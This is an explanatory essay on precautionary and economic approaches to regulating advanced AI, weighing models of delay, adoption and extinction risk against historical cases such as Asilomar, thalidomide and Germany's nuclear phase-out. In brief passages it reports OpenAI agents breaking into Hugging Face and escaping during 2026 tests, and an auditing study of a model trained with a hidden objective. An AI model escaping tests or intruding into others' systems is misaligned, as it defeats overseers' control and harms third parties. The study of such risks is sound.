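A risk that looks negligible for one model can become serious when developers keep training new ones. An official who keeps approving models because each carries only a 1 per cent risk of disaster will eventually approve one that causes a disaster.

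However, the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If developers learned enough to halve it after each model, starting from 1 per cent, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of models would be about 98 per cent. If capabilities grow faster than safety knowledge, the risk could instead rise with each model. Long-term survival depends on the risk falling quickly enough, and developers would have to show that it does.

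Taleb and his co-authors also have to show that a technology can cause ruin. They thought genetically modified crops required their principle but nuclear power did not, because its accidents are local. Many biologists rejected their claim about crops. Sunstein's warning about outdated examples applies here too, since a mathematical argument about ruin is not evidence that a particular technology causes it.

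### When both choices could end in catastrophe

Suppose that building advanced AI might kill most of humanity, but without it people might fail to stop an engineered pandemic. If one country holds back, a hostile government might build it first and use it to dominate everyone else. Nobody knows the odds of any of these outcomes.

| Version | What it recommends | Where it falls silent |
|---|---|---|
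| Weak (Rio Declaration) | Take cost-effective measures against each danger now | Whether to build advanced AI at all |
| European Commission | Evaluate the evidence, compare action with inaction, and review any measures | How much risk to accept, which it leaves to politicians |
| Strong (Wingspread) | Let developers proceed only if they make the case for safety | Who must answer for the dangers of not building |
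| Super-strong | Do not build until science shows that no damage will occur | What to do if the ban itself could cause serious harm |
| Steel | Use precautions that do not carry a comparable danger themselves | What to do if every effective precaution carries one |
| Gardiner | Avoid the worst outcome if Rawls's conditions hold | What to do when every option has an unacceptable worst outcome |
| Taleb and co-authors | Avoid any activity that risks systemic ruin | How to choose when holding back also risks ruin |

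Most of these versions of the precautionary principle assume that a safe alternative is available. If the alternative is also dangerous, people have to compare the dangers, which requires at least rough numbers.

Suppose that building AI carries a one-off 5 per cent chance of extinction but afterwards removes a separate extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year. Over 10 years, humanity's chance of surviving is 98 per cent without AI and 95 per cent with it. The chances are equal at about 26 years, and building AI is safer over longer periods. The ruin argument can therefore support taking a risk now if doing so prevents a larger cumulative risk later.

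But 0.2 per cent a year is a very high background risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that engineered pandemics had about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, over the next century. He put the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000. If AI only removed the pandemic risk, it would take about 150 years to make up for a one-off risk of 5 per cent. Making up for the risk Ord assigned to AI itself, 1 in 10, would take about 310 years. These are one person's estimates, and AI might reduce several dangers at once. It might also make engineered pandemics more likely. On present estimates, preventing other extinctions is a weak reason to hurry, and preventing ordinary deaths from disease is a better one.

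The danger from a rival is harder to deal with, because it changes what a precaution achieves. If every country stopped, nobody would run the risk of building, but a country that stopped alone would still face the danger of an AI catastrophe, from a system it did not control. A strong precautionary rule may therefore be sensible as a treaty but self-defeating as one country's policy. The policy is self-defeating only if the rival would go ahead anyway, and would not be slower or more careful once its competitor stopped. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows a rival is close takes more risks, so reducing the pressure could make both sides safer.

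None of the versions of the precautionary principle settles how domination by a rival compares with extinction. Subjects of a tyranny may eventually overthrow it, so extinction would be worse. But a government with advanced AI might make itself impossible to overthrow. People who disagree about which is worse will disagree about what precaution requires, even if they accept the same principle and the same evidence about AI.

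### Kaivanto's model of both errors

The hard case requires weighing the error of permitting something dangerous against the error of restricting something safe. Kaivanto argues that the weak precautionary principle and a weak innovation principle are compatible because each requires officials to count both errors. He reads the European companies' version of the innovation principle as a demand for this complete accounting. He considers the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's 2019 version incompatible with precaution because it would not let speculative concerns hold back concrete benefits.

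His model comes from signal detection theory, which helps people decide whether a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, is real. Scientists study a technology and give it a danger score *x*. Safe technologies score 0 on average and dangerous ones score *d*′, both with a standard deviation of 1. The larger *d*′ is, the better scientists can tell the two kinds apart. The regulator chooses a cut-off and restricts any technology that scores above it.

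The best cut-off depends on the ratio of the two expected losses. If *p* is again the chance of danger, *H* the harm and *B* the lost benefit, then

*K* = (1 − *p*) × *B* ÷ (*p* × *H*)

best cut-off = *d*′ ÷ 2 + ln(*K*) ÷ *d*′

If permitting is the worse mistake, *K* is below 1 and the cut-off falls, so weaker evidence of danger is enough to justify a restriction. If *K* is small enough, almost any score will exceed the cut-off. More evidence of the same quality would then hardly ever change the decision, so the regulator should restrict at once, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If *K* is large enough, almost no score will exceed the cut-off and the technology gets a green light. For values of *K* in between, the regulator gives an amber light and waits for the evidence.

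How lopsided the losses must be depends on the quality of the science. Suppose a regulator gives a red light only if even a safe technology would score above the cut-off at least 99 per cent of the time. Kaivanto's formula then gives these results:

| Quality of the evidence (*d*′) | Chance that a dangerous technology scores higher than a safe one | How many times larger the expected loss from permitting must be for a red light |
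|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 76% | 17 |
| 2 | 92% | 775 |

When the evidence is poor, waiting for more of it achieves little, so a modest imbalance is enough to justify action. When the evidence is better, it makes sense to follow the results unless the imbalance is enormous. The same multiples apply in reverse to a decision to go ahead, so poor evidence favours whichever side has the lower expected loss, which is not always caution. If *d*′ is zero, the rule reduces to comparing *p* × *H* with (1 − *p*) × *B*.

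Kaivanto uses this to explain why the public can become polarised. People who distrust the scientists act as if *d*′ were zero, so even a small difference in how they weigh the losses leads one group to favour a ban and another to favour no rules at all. Better and more trusted testing would narrow that disagreement, even if the two groups still valued the benefits of AI differently.

He also uses the model to justify regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a small scale for a limited time while a regulator watches. The small scale limits the possible harm, which keeps the product in the amber range while the company and the regulator learn more. By one count, 142 sandboxes were open worldwide in 2024.

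The model has serious limits for frontier AI. To calculate *K*, officials need estimates of *p*, *H* and *B*, which they lack under uncertainty. Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups would contest the figures. The costs must also be finite, so someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad cannot use the model. Each calculation applies to a specific intervention, because a ban and a reporting duty have different costs.

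Most importantly, Kaivanto does not think sandboxes work for general-purpose AI models, which have too many uses for anyone to list all the harms and benefits. He would confine sandboxes to specific applications. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that frameworks derived from the precautionary principle suit large language models badly, and that governments should regulate particular applications instead (AEI, 2024). Regulating applications would work for an AI system that diagnoses patients or approves loans, but it would not have restrained the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

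## What waiting is worth

Under Kaivanto's amber light, a regulator waits for evidence before deciding. In the 1970s, economists worked out what such a wait is worth in debates about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a natural area without knowing how much people will value it later. If she leaves a canyon alone, she can still flood it in ten years, but she can't undo the flooding. Leaving it alone therefore has an option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

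A project can have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing, even for a planner who is not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. The argument holds only if nobody can undo the step and waiting will bring knowledge that could change the decision.

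### A worked example

Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 20 this year and 80 later, but has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it also causes an irreversible loss of 1,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 + 80 − 5% × 1,000 | 50 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 80 − 5% × 1,000 | 30 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test, then release only if safe | 95% × 80 | 76 |

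Waiting for the test is worth 26 more than releasing today. The delay loses 20 in benefits, but the test is worth 46 on average, because one time in 20 it prevents a net loss of 920. An official who asked only whether the benefits of release exceed the expected harm would still approve release today.

Real tests miss some dangerous systems. If the test catches a dangerous system with probability *q* and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 30 + 46*q*. This is better than releasing now if *q* is above about 43 per cent. False alarms reduce the value of waiting, because society gives up a safe system worth 80. If the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems, waiting is better than releasing now only if the test wrongly rejects less than about 22 per cent of safe ones.

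The same calculation sometimes favours immediate release. If the chance of danger is 1 per cent, releasing now is worth 90 and waiting for even a perfect test is worth only 79. With these benefits and losses, and no false alarms, waiting is better only when the chance of danger multiplied by *q* exceeds about 2.2 per cent. If the possible loss were 10,000, this threshold would drop to 0.2 per cent.

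### Why use should start slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. In the model, many sectors start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and then some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. For example, a better text generator can also produce better disinformation.

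Every year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main example, the technology starts with a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

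*N* − *O* > *p* × *λ* × *η* × [*O* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*₀) + (*δ* − 1) × *N* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*₁)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is its gain this year from switching. On the right, *p* is the current chance that the new technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which such a disaster appears, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The square brackets hold the loss from being stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which all future damage exceeds the new technology's output. The damage is *δ* times the new technology's output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

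Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of adopters cannot switch back. They set the discount rate at 4 per cent and the old technology's growth at 2 per cent. Their condition then gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is disastrous | Sectors that should have adopted it, if it grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
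|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The sectors with the least to lose adopt AI first. Halving *p* roughly doubles the potential damage that is acceptable in a sector, so more sectors adopt AI in each decade without a disaster than in the one before.

If the damage a technology could do exceeds its output, faster growth means it should eventually spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. And when growth is rapid, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. If the damage would be less than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

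Companies left to themselves adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a company's own loss is the square root of the damage to society, so that when the damage is four times output, the company loses only twice output. After 30 years, companies in 92 per cent of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology, when 29 per cent would be best. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

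A tax on using the technology could slow its adoption. One rate for all sectors is enough if companies bear the most damage themselves in the sectors where the technology does the most damage to society, as in the square-root example. But a single rate cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so if that order would be wrong, officials would have to set a separate rate for each sector. Where separate rates are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it. They prove that some restriction of this kind improves on non-intervention whenever companies bear only part of the damage. Officials would have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but would not need an exact figure for each.

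The table's figures of 40 or 50 years are much less certain than the general pattern. If a disaster typically took four years to appear instead of 20, the same condition would lead to full adoption of the slower-growing technology after about 18 years. In the model, the new technology also improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it, so waiting never slows progress. But AI companies fund some of their research with revenue from customers, so a long restriction on use would probably slow progress somewhat.

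### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which AI has been adopted. If nobody uses AI, society learns nothing about its harms, and waiting resembles the choice worth 30 in the example above.

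Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, a harmful technology also does damage of 4 in each period, and the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. If people can't learn from use whether the technology is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If the first period of use reveals the harm and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent, because they can avoid the damage in the second period.

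The answer is more mixed when nobody can stop. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, it would be right to adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but with learning it is better to begin with about 69 per cent of uses and expand if nothing goes wrong. At 27 per cent, it would be right to adopt nothing without learning, but with learning it is worth beginning with about 45 per cent. Being cautious therefore means going slower than someone inclined to go ahead would, but it can also mean going faster than someone inclined to refuse.

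Gans adds that a lesson is useful only if people have an alternative to switch to. If every developer has spent years on one design, a regulator who discovers its faults may find no good substitute. He would therefore fund research on neglected designs even while one dominates the market. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans separately models two competing research paths and finds that liability after the fact does better than prior restrictions in many cases, depending on how large the harm is relative to the benefits. That advantage shrinks when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

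People learn about AI both by using it and by testing it in laboratories. Laboratory tests could not have shown how chatbots would change homework, because that depended on how millions of students and teachers reacted. But before releasing a model, developers can test whether it can break into computers. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 revealed this ability, but the agents escaped and did real damage, so learning in the laboratory can be dangerous too.

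Gans's case for early use is strong for harms like the effect on homework but weak for catastrophes, because he assumes that society always survives the first period and can apply what it learned. He also assumes that people discover problems in proportion to use, which overstates the need for a wide release if the first 1 per cent of users would run into most of the problems.

### Growth against extinction

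Lost output is a poor measure of extinction, which leaves nobody to enjoy any output at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* for each year of use, but each year also carries a probability *r* of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < *g* ÷ *r*

The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is roughly 6. With *g* at 10 per cent and *r* at 1 per cent, the right side is 10, so the AI is worth using at first. But as people get richer, they value staying alive more highly relative to further consumption, and the left side rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop using the AI.

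How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer:

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| One quarter | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| One eighth | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If *r* is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side is only 5, and society should never start, whichever row is correct.

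On the assumptions in the middle row, well-being has a ceiling. By Jones's figures, life with infinite consumption would be only one sixth better than an average American's life today, so no amount of economic growth would justify more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. An AI that cured fatal diseases could justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra income does.

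Counting future generations doesn't change the basic result, because growth would benefit the same future people whom extinction would prevent from living, so their number cancels out. Jones describes his values for *r* as "completely made up", and the result changes sharply between 1 and 2 per cent. His basic model also has no option to pause while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden added one in his extension of *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his calculations, and in the corrected version some pauses are worthwhile.

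Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that growth could itself make people safer. In his model, the yearly risk of extinction is proportional to

consumption^*ε* ÷ safety spending^*β*

where *ε* sets how strongly consumption raises the risk and *β* how strongly protection lowers it. Richer people care less about further consumption and more about survival, so they move workers and scientists into safety. The risk rises at first and later falls. In between, society passes through a "time of perils", in which it can build dangerous technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth raises the risk in the short run but shortens this period.

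If the period lasts 50 years at a risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 61 per cent chance of getting through it. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts 25 years at the same yearly risk, the chance is 78 per cent. People who give great weight to future generations have the most reason to want the period shortened, since almost everyone who would benefit has not been born.

The argument depends on the kind of risk. Gan distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous capability exists, from step risk, which comes with each advance however slowly developers make it. Faster growth shortens exposure only to state risk. If each of 50 advances carried the 1 per cent risk, instead of each of 50 years, going twice as fast would leave the chance of survival unchanged at 61 per cent.

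Two other assumptions are just as important. The first is that *ε* is not much larger than *β*. If it is, growth raises the risk faster than protection can reduce it, and the dangerous period may never end. The second is that someone will move resources into safety as the danger grows. The planner in Aschenbrenner's model does this, but the developers in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues have reasons not to.

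### People alive now and people not yet born

The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves future generations out deliberately. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, rather than never, then increases their expected remaining life if

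(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A delay becomes worthwhile when it makes the launch safer. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for someone who values distant years as much as near ones:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
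|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years of life on average. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by at least about 2.5 per cent in relative terms. If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth in a year, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent. That relative gain of exactly 2.5 per cent is only about enough to justify the year's wait, so the best delay is short.

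The assumed death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but a one-year delay would still lead to less than a third of the deaths the model assumes. At the actual death rate, and with safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting another year would be worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds about 7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the model.

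In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months, or a few years, before full deployment. Researchers would make their fastest progress on safety once they had the actual system to study, and they could launch early if it passed its tests or wait if it failed. This is another case of option value, but it depends on most of the danger coming with deployment. A system that escaped during training or testing would do its damage before the pause could help.

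He also acknowledges that people's interests differ. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch. Progress in ordinary medicine would favour a later one, because it would make waiting less risky.

Critics mostly attack the person-affecting view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several objected that counting only existing people's own years leaves out their wishes for their children to have good lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse it as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he is closer than most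 people to the group who gain from speed.

The weight given to future people can reverse the answer to whether waiting is worthwhile. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to wait a decade if one cares mainly about patients now in hospital and the other about the next thousand generations.

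### What to do with the time

Delay makes AI safer in Bostrom's model because he assumes that safety research progresses in the meantime. Gan examines the resources that research would take by dividing a company's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50 per cent, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. The safety share is close to the 6 per cent that Anthropic reported for its own AI research in a sample week. Over 18 months, the company's models go from automating a programmer's work to outperforming top experts at everything, and Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over that period.

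More computing power for safety has to come from either customer service or capability research. If the company takes it from customers, they get a worse service, but new capabilities still arrive on the original dates. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new capability, but the dangers of existing models also last longer. Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of computing power, so halving the share for capability research slows that research by only 29 per cent.

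In his main scenario, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth. The company spends relatively more on safety early, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting assumption is lower. The best policy he tested that also slows capability research does less than one percentage point better.

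So at that level of spending, extra safety research provides nearly all the benefit and extra time adds little. Slowing capability research becomes more attractive if much safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, because the delay gives that progress more time. It also becomes more attractive if society wants a larger reduction in risk, because each further reduction hurts customers more than the last. A regulator who really believed that the chance of catastrophe was 75 per cent would be unlikely to settle for reducing it to 51 per cent.

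A rule that sets aside computing power for safety would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can see that a company is using its chips far more easily than they can tell what the research is for, and some legitimate safety work makes models more capable.

In the worked example, a useful wait is worth 46 more than a useless one, entirely because of the test. If nobody improves the tests during a year's pause, *q* stays the same and the delay still subtracts 20. Somebody has to decide before the pause begins what researchers should find out and which results would end the pause.

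### What nobody has measured

The models need several numbers that no one has:

- **The chance of catastrophe.** Acemoglu and Lensman took the median answer of about 10 per cent from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to include lesser disasters. Gan's 75 per cent is a judgment, like Jones's 1 and 2 per cent.
- **The yearly rate of safety progress.** Bostrom tries everything from no progress to a 99 per cent fall in risk each year, and his best delays range from nothing to decades.
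- **How much people can learn without wide use.** This decides between the advice of Acemoglu and Lensman and that of Gans, and the answer is probably different for each harm.
- **How many users could switch back.** The assumption that half could not is only an illustration.
- **The benefits at stake.** Nobody knows whether advanced AI would add 20 years to people's lives, 1,000 years or none.
- **The accuracy of safety tests.** Nobody knows *q* for the dangers that matter most, or how often a test would condemn a safe model.

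Test accuracy is probably the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether testers find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, and the team without that access did not. Four attempts to find one planted fault are far too few to estimate *q*, but the result suggests that *q* depends partly on how much access developers give testers.

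## How caution worked with earlier technologies

People have often restricted a technology before they had the numbers these models need. In some cases the restriction now looks wise, and in others people seem to have given up a lot for it. Comparing the cases fairly means asking the same questions about each: what people knew when they acted, who had to prove what, what the rule restricted, how it changed later, and what people gave up because of it.

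### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut out a piece of one organism's DNA and join it to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The result, recombinant DNA, is the basis of genetic engineering. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might have spread from a laboratory worker to other people.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their request would delay worthwhile research. Many scientists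 protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained on hold. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

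NIH scientists then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse cancer virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

The rules did delay some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in Britain, but failed there because rat DNA had contaminated its samples. That summer Genentech, a new company, and its academic partners made human insulin using a gene built chemically, a method the guidelines hardly restricted. Their insulin went on sale a few years later, so the delay to patients was probably short.

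Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had chosen who came, and most of those they chose wanted to do the research. They had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The participants therefore worked out how to do the experiments safely and hardly discussed whether society wanted them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up that question in 1976 and halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A review board of local residents questioned experts for months, and in early 1977 the council let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. The residents' verdict suggests that the scientists had not badly misjudged the danger, but scientists with an interest in the answer had set the terms, and outsiders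 did not check them for two years.

Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will hold back for a few months when colleagues they respect ask them to. The danger turned out to be small, so the episode provides little evidence that holding back prevents disasters.

### Medicines after thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and injured about 10,000 babies worldwide before its maker withdrew it there in late 1961. The old American rules kept it off the market only because Frances Kelsey, a stubborn examiner at the FDA, repeatedly asked the company seeking to sell it there for more data. Even so, the company gave tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients.

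The 1962 law, whose drawbacks Peltzman tried to measure, has kept the burden of proof on drug companies for more than 60 years. It also required them to get patients' consent in trials, and it applied the new test of effectiveness to medicines already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 older products ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that few of the earlier drugs had been useless.

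The rule has since become more flexible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and protested that people were dying while officials waited for evidence. From 1992 the agency could approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later confirm that patients benefited. Companies still had to supply the proof, but could provide part of it after approval when the drug was for patients who had most to lose from waiting.

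### From a theory about spray cans to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, for which hydrocarbon propellants and pump sprays were cheap replacements, but still allowed them in refrigeration. Growth in other uses and other countries then largely offset the reduction.

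British scientists reported in May 1985 that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. They suspected CFCs, but others proposed solar activity or changing winds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still debating this, and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments through the ozone hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was the cause.

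The treaty was designed so that governments could tighten its limits on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990 they changed the target from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund to help cover their costs.

The prospect of regulation also affected how hard companies looked for alternatives. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when further limits looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Some of the replacements had drawbacks, as Kaivanto's account of refrigeration showed, but the ozone layer is recovering. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

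### When caution did the damage

Germany had 17 nuclear reactors when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. The German government took eight of them offline within days. That May, an official review found German plants sturdier than Fukushima in several respects, but the government still decided to close all 17 reactors by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the first ten closures. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records of German power plants from 2010 to 2017. Given demand, the weather and fuel prices, it predicted how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, and hard coal supplied more than half of the replacement. The economists then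 estimated how many deaths the extra coal smoke caused, using published estimates of the harm from large European power plants.

They estimated more than 1,100 extra deaths a year, which they valued at $8.7 billion. A second method, based on air pollution monitors and counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres of a plant, gave $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths at the same value per life. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts the total at 5,800 deaths, while the campaign group WePlanet claims 24,000 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). All these estimates depend on assumptions about what Germany would have burned without the phase-out.

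The closures also removed some risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues put the total social cost of the closures at $12 billion a year and cite estimates of $330 billion to $750 billion for Fukushima. On those figures, closing ten reactors would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 28 to 63 years. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident about every 700 years. To justify the policy on these grounds, Germans would have to believe their reactors were more than ten times as dangerous as the world average.

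In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the country's nuclear phase-out. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a death from polluted air to a particular power station. The damage came from closing nuclear plants before coal plants. Closing coal plants first could have reduced both dangers. The decision was also hard to reverse, because operators began dismantling the reactors and the trained staff left.

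The harm from Europe's caution over genetically modified (GM) crops is less certain. The European Union requires companies to show that their crops are safe, and it approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals unduly but did not rule on whether the crops were safe. A European Commission review of 130 EU-funded research projects concluded in 2010 that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2015 the EU nevertheless let each member country ban growing them for reasons other than safety, and most did so in all or part of their territory.

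Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent on average and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers probably gave up less than those averages. Opponents also had objections that safety studies couldn't settle, such as dislike of a few companies controlling the seed supply. European farmers still feed their animals imported GM soya. In December 2025, after 25 years of research, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules, so the EU did respond to evidence, but very slowly.

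### Late warnings and false alarms

With asbestos, by contrast, governments acted too late. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of such cases, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when a British factory inspector reported that the sharp dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that asbestos workers had a much higher risk of lung cancer. Around 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer that can appear 40 years after exposure. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and Britain in 1999.

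The agency cites a Dutch estimate of the harm from the last part of that delay. A ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have saved about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims the Netherlands expected between 1969 and 2030, along with about €19 billion in building work and compensation. The burden of proof was on workers and their doctors, and meanwhile builders put asbestos into homes and schools, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described.

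Supporters of permissionless innovation complain that officials overlook the benefits a restriction blocks. The European Environment Agency makes the opposite complaint, that preventing harm has visible costs now while the costs of doing nothing are vague and come later. Either oversight is possible, so it would help to know how often precaution turns out to be unnecessary.

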